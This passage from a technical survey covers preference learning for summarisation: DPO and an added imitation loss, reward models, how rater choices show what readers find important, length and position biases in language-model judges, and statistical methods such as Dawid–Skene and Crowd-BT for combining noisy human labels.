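Subtracting the second from the first gives ‖*g<sub>c</sub>* − *g<sub>r</sub>*‖², which is never negative, so a small enough step never narrows the gap. But the chosen text becomes less likely whenever *g<sub>c</sub>* · *g<sub>r</sub>* is larger than ‖*g<sub>c</sub>*‖². For example, with *g<sub>c</sub>* = (1, 0) and *g<sub>r</sub>* = (2, 1), the chosen text changes by −1 and the rejected text by −3.

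Training on comparisons can lower the probability of the preferred text along with the rejected one when the two are similar, because their gradients then point in much the same direction. Two summaries of the same article often share most of their words. In a test on a small model, Jian and colleagues saw the preferred text's probability rise slowly at first and then fall, while the rejected text's fell throughout.

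The lost probability must move to other texts, possibly including one that no rater has seen. Jian and colleagues trained a model on right and wrong answers to 11 × 12, leaving out the answer it had been most likely to give. The right answers became more likely and the wrong ones less likely, as intended, but the omitted answer also became more likely. Similarly, a rater might choose a summary that mentions the closing date over one that mentions the detour, and training could then favour a third summary that mentions neither.

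A fall isn't always a mistake, though. If both summaries are poor, the ideal model should write both less often, but a comparison can't show that both are poor.

### Adding the imitation loss back

An obvious remedy is to charge the model for making the chosen text less likely:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{new}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x).$$

The second term is the imitation loss, with the rater's chosen text in place of a reference summary. In the example above, this term would rise as the log-probability fell from −40 to −45, offsetting some of the improvement in the DPO loss, and a larger weight λ would offset more of it.

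Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, tried five weights for the imitation term, from 0.01 to 0.5, on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on general chat. At 0.5, the term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The best weight on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, was 0.03, which makes the term about 6% as large as the DPO loss.

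| Method | Win rate corrected for length | Uncorrected win rate | Chosen text more likely than rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with imitation term (λ = 0.03) | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| Yuan and colleagues' own method | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

The imitation term helped a little after the correction for length and made no difference before it. On new pairs of answers (last column), the model trained with DPO gave the preferred answer a higher probability only 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

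Yuan and colleagues attribute much of this to the starting model. Suppose it gives the rejected text a log-probability 3 higher than the chosen one, and training has cut that gap to 1. The model still gives the rejected text the higher probability, but DPO measures progress from the starting model, so with β at 1 the pair's weight in training has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. Their method ignores the starting model on pairs where that model favours the rejected text, and otherwise works like DPO.

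For summaries, these are the pairs in which raters disagree with the habits of the people who wrote the references. If Reddit authors usually leave out a fact that raters want to see, DPO will make the model more likely to include it, but the updates may shrink before including it becomes more likely than leaving it out. This limits the effect of noisy choices, but a trained summariser's choice of facts can then understate how strongly the raters disagreed with the reference writers.

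Jian and colleagues used a more elaborate method, alternating between imitation and preference training so that imitation keeps correcting the model. After imitation alone, a small model's accuracy on school maths was 44.3%. Ordinary DPO lowered it to 35.4%, while their method raised it to 49.3%. Their method also won in what they call a summarisation test, but its data came from the same general chat collection that Yuan and colleagues used. Neither study therefore provides much evidence about whether an imitation term helps a model choose the right facts for a summary.

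### A reward learned from reference summaries

Imitation can also replace comparisons altogether. *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, which trains a Reddit summariser by treating reference summaries as preferred to the model's own, justifies this with the same formula as DPO. It looks for the reward whose ideal summariser would give the reference summaries the highest probability. With β set to 1, the gradient for improving the reward model is

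$$\text{average of } \nabla r \text{ over reference summaries} \; - \; \text{average of } \nabla r \text{ over the model's own summaries.}$$

Training raises the reward for whatever is more common in the references than in the model's output. If 90% of reference summaries give a closing date and only 60% of the model's do, the reward for closing dates goes up. The summariser then trains against the new reward and mentions closing dates more often, and the two steps alternate until the rates match.

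This is a neat way to find out how the reference writers' priorities differ from the model's. The study reports that, with ChatGPT as the judge, its summariser won more often than both plain imitation and a DPO-based method that used the same examples. But the reward can't separate importance from other differences, so if the references are also shorter or more casual than the model's summaries, it will favour shorter, more casual summaries too.

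It is also unclear why the method should beat imitation. Any summariser is the ideal one for some reward, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities to the starting model's. If the reward model could represent every possible reward, finding the reward that makes the references most likely would be the same as finding the summariser that makes them most likely, which is imitation.

### Why a separate reward model can help

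The same puzzle applies to comparisons. In practice, reinforcement learning with a reward model often works better than DPO, even though both have the same ideal solution and the reward model can't add any information to the raters' choices. Rafailov and colleagues, however, found that DPO worked better.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examined several explanations in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The one they found most convincing is that judging summaries is easier to learn than writing them. A fairly simple reward model can fit the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then considers only summarisers that are optimal for some simple reward model. DPO has to search a much larger set with the same number of comparisons. They tested this on Reddit posts by asking for two-word summaries, which should be about as easy to write as to judge. In that test, reinforcement learning with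 a reward model no longer had an advantage over DPO.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study at Anthropic, fits this explanation. It compared models that imitated good answers with models trained to rank answers. Ranking was much better at identifying the better answer when the data contained several levels of quality, and its lead often grew with model size, but the two methods performed similarly when answers were simply right or wrong. The study tested only how well models recognised good answers, so it doesn't show which method would write better ones, but it suggests that imitation is an inefficient way to train a model to judge answers.

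If this explanation is right, a reward model helps because it has a built-in assumption that raters' choices follow a fairly simple rule. That assumption is useful when the rule is something like "include what the author wants advice about", but less so when raters also slightly prefer longer summaries, because "choose the longer summary" is an even simpler rule and the model may learn to favor it.

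## What raters' choices between summaries reveal about importance

A reward model that favours long summaries may accurately model its raters. The raters may like length for its own sake, or they may like the extra facts a longer summary can include. These explanations imply very different things about what raters find important, and collecting more choices doesn't always show which one is right.

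### When the key fact is always in the longer summary

Suppose raters compare pairs of summaries of the Harwick article. In every pair, only one summary gives the closing date, and that summary is always ten words longer. Raters choose it 80% of the time. A simple model of their choices adds a preference for the date, *a*, to a preference for each extra word, *b*:

$$\log \text{odds} = a + 10b.$$

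An 80% win rate means log odds of 1.39. That fits raters who care only about the date (*a* = 1.39, *b* = 0), raters who care only about length (*a* = 0, *b* = 0.139) and every mixture in between. With a million more comparisons of this kind, we could estimate the 1.39 very precisely but still not know how much of it comes from the date and how much from length.

Suppose we add pairs of equal length, and the summary with the date wins 65% of them. The length term drops out for these pairs, so *a* is 0.62 and *b* must be about 0.077. Raters therefore prefer both the date and the extra length. If neither summary had the date, one that was ten words longer would win about 68% of comparisons.

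When the summaries are the same length, the meaning of the 65% depends on the ten words the other summary has in place of the date. If they describe the detour, raters are choosing between the date and the detour. If they are filler, such as "according to information that the council has now made public", raters are choosing between the date and no extra fact. The comparison with the detour is closer to the choice a summariser faces, because under a length limit, including one fact means leaving out another.

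The summaries in a pair should match in more than length. If one summary copies the sentence with the date from the article and paraphrases the rest, raters may choose that summary because the copied sentence is easy to check, as they perhaps did in 2019. A statistical correction, like the length term OpenAI used in 2020, can adjust for such differences without discarding pairs. But a correction for length still needs some pairs in which the longer summary lacks the fact.

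### Breaking OpenAI's comparisons into features

Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, tried to work out what influenced raters' choices in the data OpenAI had published. They took 5,000 random pairs of Reddit summaries and labelled each summary's features. They computed some by counting, such as the summary's length quartile and how much of the post's wording it reused. For the others, GPT-4 judged whether the summary was fluent and clear and whether it kept the post's style and purpose. GPT-4 also split the summary into single facts and checked whether each was true to the post and related to its main focus.

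They then ran a Bradley–Terry tournament between the features. Features the summaries share drop out, and every remaining feature of the chosen summary counts as beating every remaining feature of the rejected one. In the paper's example, two summaries of a post by an unemployed computer science graduate have seven and eight features left, so a single choice counts as 56 wins.

The team also built 2,058 Reddit pairs and 1,254 news pairs from OpenAI's 1-to-7 quality scores, by pairing summaries of the same text that had different scores. The fitted strengths imply these probabilities that one feature beats another:

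| Features compared | Reddit choices | Reddit scores | News scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest quarter over shortest quarter | 71% | 78% | 94% |
| No invented facts over more than two | 85% | 74% | 82% |
| No off-focus facts over two | 75% | 77% | 84% |

Raters' strongest preferences depended on the material. On Reddit, they most favored summaries that kept the post's purpose, such as asking for advice, followed by summaries that were clear. For news, they most favored summaries that were among the longest. They disliked much the same things in either case, namely summaries that were too short, reused little of the source, strayed from its focus or contained made-up facts.

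Purpose's top ranking may mainly show that the raters followed their instructions. OpenAI had told them to check that a summary kept the post's purpose, and Hu and colleagues adapted their questions for GPT-4 from those instructions.

A more serious problem is that the method credits a win to every feature of the chosen summary. Suppose raters care only about the closing date, so they always choose the summary that includes it. If that summary is longer in 90 pairs out of 100 and shorter in the other ten, "long" beats "short" by 90 to 10, although nobody paid any attention to length. If a model estimated the effects of date and length together, the ten pairs in which raters chose the shorter summary would show that length didn't matter.

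Hu and colleagues call their assumption "quite strong". As a check, they added meaningless random features, and none of these came out near the top or bottom. This doesn't rule out confounders, which aren't random. In their data, short summaries tended to cover little of the source, so the 94% for news could reflect a preference for length, coverage or both.

The features also don't describe which facts a summary contains. The coverage feature counts reused wording, whether or not the content is important, and the label for focus is only yes or no. Two summaries about the bridge, one with the closing date and one with the cost, could have identical features. The stable dislikes show what spoils a summary for nearly everyone, but not how people rank facts that all belong in it.

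### What a summariser keeps when space runs out

A length limit removes one confounder by design. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* had 13 models summarise texts at lengths from 10 to 200 words. It assumes that a summariser short of space drops the least important content first.

The texts were 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. GPT-4o wrote questions that summaries of each kind of text typically answer, and the researchers merged paraphrases, leaving 10 to 21 questions per kind. Another model answered each question from the full text and split the answer into separate claims. A question's score at a given summary length is the share of those claims that the summary supports. If the answer about who took part in a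 trial contains six claims and the 50-word summary supports three, the question scores 0.5.

For the clinical trials, even 10-word summaries usually gave the focus of the study and the condition treated. Study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. When a model summarised the same text five times, agreement between runs on which claims to include was about 0.75 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

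*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* also reports that question scores from separate runs correlated at 0.98 on average. But selecting content at random gave 0.92, because averaging over 90 to 200 documents smooths out most of the variation however the content is selected. The agreement on individual claims is therefore better evidence that the models have steady priorities.

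The priorities in the summaries differed from the experts'. Eighteen experts rated how important every question would be to a typical reader in their field, from 1 to 5. All three physicians gave a trial's significant statistical results a 5, but these results scored 2.5 in the summaries after conversion to the same scale. The authors' recommendations scored 4.6 in the summaries and 2.0 with the physicians. One physician thought readers should draw such conclusions themselves.

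The correlation between summaries and experts is weak on average but varies widely by kind of text. On meetings, where the experts agreed best with one another, four of the models reached 0.51 to 0.59, compared with 0.16 for random selection. This result is respectable but rough, because it rests on only ten questions. On clinical abstracts, random selection (0.31) did about as well as the main models (0.24 to 0.34). These figures come from the 200-word summaries, a length that is barely a limit for a 290-word abstract, but the shorter summaries didn't match the physicians any better.

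Random selection matched the experts to some extent, which points to another confounder. The main treatment in a trial appears throughout the abstract, so almost any extract will answer a question about it. A high score may therefore mean that the information is hard to avoid rather than that it is important.

### Asking the model directly

Models' ratings of importance only partly match their summaries, although asking for ratings would be much simpler. When the same study gave models nearly the same rating instructions as the experts, the models' ratings correlated with what their own summaries kept at only 0.33 on average, and at 0.56 for the best model, GPT-4o-mini. Weaker models' ratings were also less consistent. Repeated ratings by OLMo, a small open model, correlated at 0.20, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4o.

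A model's stated priorities are a poor guide to what its summaries include, but they can match people's priorities better than the summaries do. GPT-4o's direct ratings of questions correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.53, compared with 0.25 for the priorities inferred from its summaries. One likely reason is that the experts also rated questions rather than writing summaries.

A newer study found a closer match, again by asking for a ranking. In *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), who work for the highlighting company Glasp, used passages that readers had highlighted for themselves on 120 web pages, with at least 12 readers per page. Readers tend to highlight early sentences and long ones, so any program that keeps such sentences will seem to match their choices. To remove this effect, the researchers compared each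 frequently highlighted sentence with unhighlighted sentences on the same page that had nearly the same position and relative length.

GPT-5.4 ranked sentences by importance, and its top fifth included 38% of the popular sentences and 20% of their matched neighbours. On the main measure, which averages this difference over pages, GPT-5.4 scored 0.196. A single human reader, scored the same way against the other readers, got 0.182. A 1958 method that counts words got 0.088, nearly half of GPT-5.4's score. Selecting the sentences at the start of the page lost its whole advantage after matching, as it should.

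Matching excluded 38% of the popular sentences because they had no suitable neighbour, but controlling for position alone would have been worse. When the researchers simulated programs that ignored readers' choices and selected sentences by position and length, controlling only for position still produced a false effect in 20% to 36% of the simulations.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe acknowledge that their result seems to contradict the weak correlations in the earlier study, and they don't resolve the conflict. The difference in tasks may explain part of it. They asked for a ranking, while the earlier study mainly looked at summaries, and GPT-4o's results differed by a factor of two between those tasks. Rewording their own prompt also changed the result by a factor of two. Highlights also differ from expert ratings as evidence, because they record what someone wanted to keep, which may be a well-turned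 phrase as easily as the main point.

### Inferring priorities from scores

Peyrard and West's KLearn, introduced earlier for its overall results, needs no list of features drawn up in advance. It estimates a value for every word from the way people scored summaries. With both weights in Peyrard's formula set to 1, the score of a summary *S* simplifies to

$$\text{score}(S) = H(S) + \sum_i s_i \log\frac{d_i}{k_i}.$$

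Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is word *i*'s share of the summary, *d<sub>i</sub>* is its share of the source, and *k<sub>i</sub>* is how familiar it is to the reader. *H*(*S*) is the entropy of the summary's words, which rises with variety, so repetitive summaries score lower. The familiarities are unknown. Training adjusts them, using the same logistic loss as a reward model, until the formula gives higher scores to the summaries that people scored higher. If someone scores a summary that mentions the cost above a similar one that mentions the detour, training lowers the familiarity of "cost" and raises that of "detour".

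Length and style affect this approach less than they affect an analysis of overall preferences. The formula uses shares of words, so repeating the whole summary would not change its score. The formula had to match human Pyramid scores, which measure only content.

Peyrard and West fitted separate familiarities for each of the 16 annotators who had scored summaries in the 2008 and 2009 competitions. Some annotators differed a lot from the rest. Averaging several annotators' estimates predicted scores on the remaining data better, and it hardly mattered which annotators were included. But the test measured agreement with the whole group's scores, so an annotator with unusual but sensible priorities would count as a source of error. Each estimate also depends on which summaries the annotator scored, so two annotators' estimates could differ because they had worked on different topics.

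The values need careful interpretation. The words the method treated as most familiar included "said", "also" and "like", while "kill", "announcement" and "investigation" were among the least familiar. Those results are plausible. But when Peyrard and West replaced words with broad topics from Wikipedia, politics and the military came out as familiar, and television series and card games as unfamiliar. Taken literally, this would mean that people who read these news summaries wanted less about politics and more about card games.

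A better explanation, from Peyrard and West, is that politics and war are frequent in news, the competing summarisers relied too heavily on frequency, and raters marked them down for it. Choices between summaries therefore show what people wanted more of than these summarisers gave them. The same people could appear to have different priorities if the summarisers had different flaws.

### Counting mentions

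*What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) points out that people asked to rate importance directly can give different ratings because they know different things or have different ideas of what importance means. An alternative is to have several people write summaries and count how many mention each item, as the Pyramid method does.

In *Not Worth Mentioning?*, Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine (2026) graded propositions, which are roughly single clauses, by how many summaries of a text mentioned them. Their pilot used 32 English texts, from court transcripts to travel guides, with five summaries each. Annotators marked which summaries mentioned each of the 3,779 propositions, so every proposition received a grade from 0 to 5.

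About 72% of the propositions appeared in none of the five summaries. Among the rest, the largest group appeared in only one. Earlier work on the people and things in a text found that most of them also never appear in a summary, but that the next largest group appears in all five. Summary writers seem to agree fairly well on who or what a text is about, but much less on what to say about them. A reader comparing two summaries of the Harwick article could expect both to mention the bridge. The interesting differences would be in which facts they include about it.

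The pilot also shows why sentences are a rather coarse unit for measuring importance. About half of the sentences that a summary drew on contributed only some of their clauses. In Zopf's comparisons of sentences, the unimportant part of a sentence got the same score as the important part.

Even deciding whether a summary mentions a proposition takes judgement. Annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.65 under the strictest rule and 0.84 when the researchers accepted any of several near-duplicates and ignored looser matches. Zeldes and colleagues then tried to predict the grades from a proposition's length, its position and its role in the structure of the text. Structural centrality was the best predictor, but the full model correctly predicted whether any summary would mention a proposition 73.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% for always guessing "no".

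### Do people prefer summaries that answer important questions?

Good evidence about salience would link separate ratings of importance to choices between summaries of equal length. *Which questions should I answer?* (Yating Wu, Mangla and colleagues, 2024; not the Wu of OpenAI's book study) comes close. Linguistics students rated 1,766 questions that might occur to someone partway through an article or talk. They scored each question from 1 to 5 by how much an answer would help the reader understand the article or talk. Their agreement was good, at 0.63 to 0.75 on the chance-corrected scale. Higher-rated questions were more likely to be answered later in the same text, with a correlation of 0.65.

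The researchers then made three summaries of 230 to 250 words for each of 34 news articles. GPT-4 wrote one. Flan-T5, a weaker model, wrote another, which GPT-4 tidied up. GPT-4 also wrote the third, with instructions to leave out the important topics. Five people ranked the summaries by content rather than style. The researchers also scored each summary by adding up the ratings of the questions it answered. On average, these scores gave the same order as the people's rankings, with totals of 21.9, 16.3 and 8.8. The scores correlated with the individual rankings at 0.53.

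Length can't explain this result, which makes it better evidence than most win rates, but it has two weaknesses. The third summary was very unlikely to do well because it was written under instructions to miss the point. Also, a summary's total rises with every question it answers, important or not, so a plain count of answers might have predicted the rankings equally well. Comparing summaries that answer the same number of questions, but of different importance, would show whether importance itself affects the rankings.

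GPT-4 was again poor at rating importance on request. Its ratings had a correlation of at most 0.42 with the students', even when it was given worked examples, while a much smaller model trained on the students' ratings reached 0.62. GPT-4 gave too many questions a 4 or a 5.

### Language models as raters

Hu and colleagues also tested how well language models can stand in for human raters. On OpenAI's comparisons, GPT-4 picked the same summary as the human rater in 73% of pairs. Agreement was 81% when the rater called one summary definitely better and 61% when the rater called it only possibly better. A model is least reliable on these close calls, and many of them are probably pairs whose summaries differ only in which of two reasonable facts they include.

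Using a model as a judge can also strengthen people's existing preference for length. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of 12 model judges on general responses, the judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. On overall quality, the judges and people hardly differed when the responses were similar in length, but when one response was at least twice as long as the other, the judges favoured it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. *PRIMEAPE* notes that longer responses also contain different content, so these figures don't isolate a preference for length.

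*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates a preference for length from a preference for content by padding some answers, mostly with filler, and shortening others. A judge that likes only length and a judge that values content should both prefer the original to the shortened answer, but only the first should prefer the padded answer to the original. All five models tested could recognise the more complete answer. Claude came closest to the ideal, choosing the complete answer over the shortened one 96% of the time and tending to mark padded answers down. The same test would work well on human raters of summaries.

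Even when length is controlled, a model judge's choice may depend on the layout of the prompt. Zarei and colleagues found that a fixed length budget removed most of the advantage of longer summaries. They also showed each pair of summaries to four models in both orders. When the models had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times, and therefore different summaries, in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the layout. Random choice would do this in 50% of pairs. In seven of eight combinations of model and layout, the models favoured the position next to the article.

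*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) takes the common precaution of showing every pair in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie. The remaining verdicts look coherent. Zarei and colleagues examined sets of three summaries in which a judge had a stable winner for every pair, and at most 1.7% of these sets contained a cycle, which Bradley–Terry scores can't represent. But in the worst case, only 117 of 800 sets had a stable winner for every pair.

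The judges' verdicts were least stable for informativeness, which depends on the important facts each summary keeps and is the criterion closest to salience. These verdicts changed with the order of the summaries in a median of 43% of pairs, compared with 15% for factual consistency, 10% for coherence and 4% for fluency. This happened even though the researchers had the judges assess the four qualities separately and write an analysis before choosing, and let them declare a tie. All four judges date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may be more consistent.

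Allowing ties and asking for an analysis cut the number of verdicts that depended on the order of the summaries by 44% to 65%, mostly because the judges declared ties. Across the four qualities, they called the summaries equal in both orders in 51% to 67% of cases and consistently named a winner in only 9% to 29%. Zarei and colleagues collected no human judgements, so we don't know whether readers would also have found those summaries equally good or would have quickly noticed that one left out the main point.

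## Combining the labels of raters who make mistakes

When two raters choose different summaries of the same post, the simplest assumption is that one summary is better by a standard they share and that one of them made a mistake. If so, collecting more votes should reveal the right answer, and careful raters' votes should count for more. Many aggregation methods, which combine several raters' choices into one label, ranking or reward, are based on this assumption. The assumption is wrong if raters want different facts from a summary or have no settled view, but it was fairly reasonable for OpenAI in 2020 because the team had trained its raters to apply the researchers' criteria.

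### Three votes instead of one

In OpenAI's training data, two raters who judged the same pair of summaries agreed 72% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another on 73% of a sample of comparisons. Where enough raters had judged the same pair, Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice among three raters, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

If the researchers were always right, three votes should have helped more. A majority of three is right when all three raters are right or exactly two are. If each is right with probability 0.72 and their mistakes are independent, the probability is

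$$0.72^3 + 3 \times 0.72^2 \times 0.28 \approx 0.81.$$

But the researchers also made mistakes, which could explain most of the shortfall. Two people who are each right 84% of the time agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of pairs, the same rate at which the researchers agreed with each other. A rater who is right 82% of the time would match such a researcher on 72% of pairs. A majority of three such raters would be right 91% of the time but would match the researcher on only 78% of pairs, and even a perfect label would match on only 84%.

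This calculation is rough. The figures come from different samples, and the mistakes are unlikely to be independent because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose raters are right 94% of the time on half the pairs and guess at random on the other half. They are still right 72% of the time overall, but taking the majority of three votes raises that to only 74%, because the majority is right only half the time on the pairs where raters guess.

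When OpenAI's researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. This supports treating much of the disagreement as error, since someone who has overlooked a made-up detail will usually change their mind when a colleague points it out. But a persuasive colleague can also change someone's mind without being right. People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chat answers twice, three days apart, and repeated only 68% of their choices.

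Voting can't correct a mistake that most raters share, and can make it worse. If three raters each had a 55.8% chance of choosing the longer summary in any pair, which is the slight preference for length seen in OpenAI's data, their majority would choose it about 59% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions might also push many raters in the same direction.

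### Why OpenAI usually bought one label

Although voting makes labels more accurate, OpenAI usually collected only one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs. As a rough rule, the value of a two-way label for training is proportional to (2*a* − 1)², where *a* is the probability that the label is right, so a coin toss is worth 0 and a perfect label is worth 1. On the estimates above, a single label is worth about 0.41 and a majority of three about 0.69. The majority label is worth about 1.7 times as much as a single label but requires three labels.

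New pairs of summaries cost almost nothing, because the model writes them. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) proved that when new items are this cheap, one label per item is best for two-way choices if raters are right at least 82.5% of the time, given enough data and their method of weighting raters. OpenAI's raters were probably close to that threshold. In Khetan and colleagues' image-labelling experiments, single labels were still best with much less accurate raters.

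*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), a newer test on recordings of people expressing emotions, also found that a second extra label on the same item improved predictions less than half as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget across items worked better than concentrating it on fewer items at all 15 budget levels tested, and the difference was significant at 14 of them.

Testing differs from training because no reward model averages out the errors across similar pairs. On one toxicity dataset, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item was 9, or 20 when the analysis accounted for raters' behaviour across items.

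OpenAI also tried removing unreliable labels. For each rater, the researchers found the level of stated confidence above which the rater's choices should match theirs 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful for training, but including them still made the reward model more accurate. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. The team had already dismissed its worst raters, and by the rule above, a label from a rater who is right 70% of the time is still worth about 40% as much as a typical label.

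### Comparisons that split the raters

Low-confidence labels may also be useful because they come from close comparisons, from which a reward model can learn something it can't learn from easy ones. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the pairs in OpenAI's data that more than one rater had judged.

They made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One contained the comparisons raters agreed on most, one those they agreed on least, one a mix of agreement levels like that in the original data, and one a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested each model on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on the mixed set learned fastest and was the most accurate. The model trained on low-agreement comparisons was clearly the worst, as one would expect,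 since raters had split 11 to 11 on some of those pairs.

Gooding and Mansoor then compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The experts had rated relevance, meaning the selection of important content, separately from factual consistency, coherence and fluency. The table gives rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training comparisons | Relevance | Factual consistency | Coherence | Fluency |
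|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed agreement | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Random sample | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Highest agreement | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.09 | 0.29 | −0.13 | 0.27 |

The mixed set was best for judging importance and the high-agreement set for judging accuracy. Two of the paper's examples suggest why. In a pair that split raters 22 to 0, both summaries describe someone dating a married man who still lives with his wife, but the losing one garbles what the writer's friends think. Raters could see which was better without deciding which facts matter. In a pair that split them 11 to 11, both summaries include the question of whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip, and one also includes a question about the best route. To choose between these, raters had to decide whether the extra question was worth including.

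If this pattern holds generally, keeping only comparisons with high agreement would discard many of the choices most informative about importance. Gooding and Mansoor suggest having programs generate and label the obvious comparisons, so that people can spend their time on the subtle ones.

However, the evidence for a trade-off between importance and accuracy is weak. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random set had nearly the same distribution of agreement as the mixed set, yet the random set's model scored 0.14 lower on relevance and 0.34 higher on factual consistency. Differences that large between such similar sets suggest that the scores depended heavily on which 2,000 comparisons were in each set. Using several samples at each level of agreement would show how much.

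They also used the reward models to train a small summariser. The mixed set gave the best ROUGE scores before over-optimisation began, and the low-agreement set gave the worst. But ROUGE scores can't show whether the higher-scoring summariser chose more important facts.

### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

A team can give more weight to better raters instead of dropping comparisons. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates in medical records without knowing the right answers.

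The two-option case shows how this is possible. Suppose three raters, A, B and C, make independent mistakes, and each is equally accurate whichever summary is better. For a rater who is right with probability *a*, let *e* = 2*a* − 1. For two raters who agree with probability *g*, let *x* = 2*g* − 1. Working out the chance that both are right or both are wrong gives *x*<sub>AB</sub> = *e*<sub>A</sub>*e*<sub>B</sub>, and likewise for the other pairs, so

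$$e_A^2 = \frac{x_{AB}\,x_{AC}}{x_{BC}}.$$

If A and B agree 82% of the time and each agrees with C 58% of the time, then *e*<sub>A</sub>² is 0.64 × 0.16 / 0.16, or 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 90% for B and 60% for C. Squaring loses the sign, so the agreement rates would be the same if all three were usually wrong. The method therefore has to assume that raters are better than chance on average.

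The full Dawid–Skene method handles any number of raters and options. It typically starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and estimating each rater's error rates from it. Then it uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. Because it estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, it can detect a rater who tends to pick whichever summary is on the left.

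The weights can overturn a majority. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses the summary with the Harwick bridge's closing date, and two raters who are right 60% of the time choose the one with the detour. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the first rater's choice gives odds of 9 to 1 for the closing date, and the other two choices together give odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, to 1 for the detour. The combined odds are 4 to 1 for the closing date.

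The formula above depends on raters making mistakes independently. Suppose two raters always choose the summary that copies from the article, while a third judges carefully and agrees with each of them 60% of the time. The formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the first two and 60% for the careful rater. If OpenAI's raters in 2019 did reward copying because it was easy to check, weighting their labels by estimated accuracy could have made the problem worse.

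Dawid–Skene also needs several labels per item. With only one, raters never disagree, so the method treats every rater as perfect, as Khetan and colleagues point out. They instead train a model on the labels, compare each rater with the model's predictions, and retrain the model with better weights on the labels. On real labels of objects in photographs, from about nine raters per image, their method scored 0.451 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Standard Dawid–Skene scored 0.447, majority voting 0.433, and training on the correct labels 0.512. Their method's advantage was larger with fewer labels per image.

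### A Bradley–Terry model with careless raters

For comparisons, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, built the raters' reliability into the Bradley–Terry model. In their Crowd-BT model, rater *k* reports the true preference with probability η<sub>*k*</sub> and its reverse otherwise:

$$P(k \text{ picks } i \text{ over } j) = \eta_k \frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j} + (1-\eta_k)\frac{s_j}{s_i+s_j}.$$

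With an η of 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With an η of 0.5, the rater is tossing a coin.

Suppose three raters each judge ten pairs, and in every pair one summary's score is four times the other's. Two careful raters each choose the better summary 8 times out of 10, and a careless one with an η of 0.5 chooses it 5 times. The ordinary model pools all 30 choices, 21 of which favor the better summary, and estimates that its score is only 2.3 times the other's. Crowd-BT gives no weight to the careless rater's choices. Of the remaining 20, 16 favor the better summary, which gives the correct ratio of 4.

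Crowd-BT also has to estimate η. It first fits the scores as if every rater were reliable, then estimates each rater's η from how well their choices match those scores, and keeps alternating between the two steps. It adds an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, so that an item with no wins still gets a usable score.

Crowd-BT can work with one label per pair, because the same items appear in many pairs. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with 100 items and 4,000 labels, it ordered about 95% of pairs correctly when each label was on a separately drawn pair, but only 80% when 200 pairs had 20 labels each. OpenAI's summaries seldom appear in many comparisons, so a reward model would have to supply their scores.

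Chen and colleagues also had 624 people judge which of two passages was harder to read, using 491 documents with known reading levels. From 12,728 comparisons, Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order and the ordinary model 68.2%. Taking a majority vote on each pair first lowered the ordinary model's score to 66.9%, probably because a 3–2 vote then counts the same as a unanimous one. The gain from weighting raters was modest, but most of these raters were fairly good. In simulations, the gain was about seven points when the raters' average η was 0.67 and about 31 points when it was 0.5.

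Papers still use Crowd-BT as a baseline, for example *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026). *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models carelessness differently, multiplying the difference in log scores by a number θ between 0 and 1. A rater with a low θ makes most of their mistakes on close pairs, whereas a careless rater in Crowd-BT also gets obvious pairs wrong. Inattention seems closer to the Crowd-BT model, and difficulty telling two decent summaries apart seems closer to the θ model.

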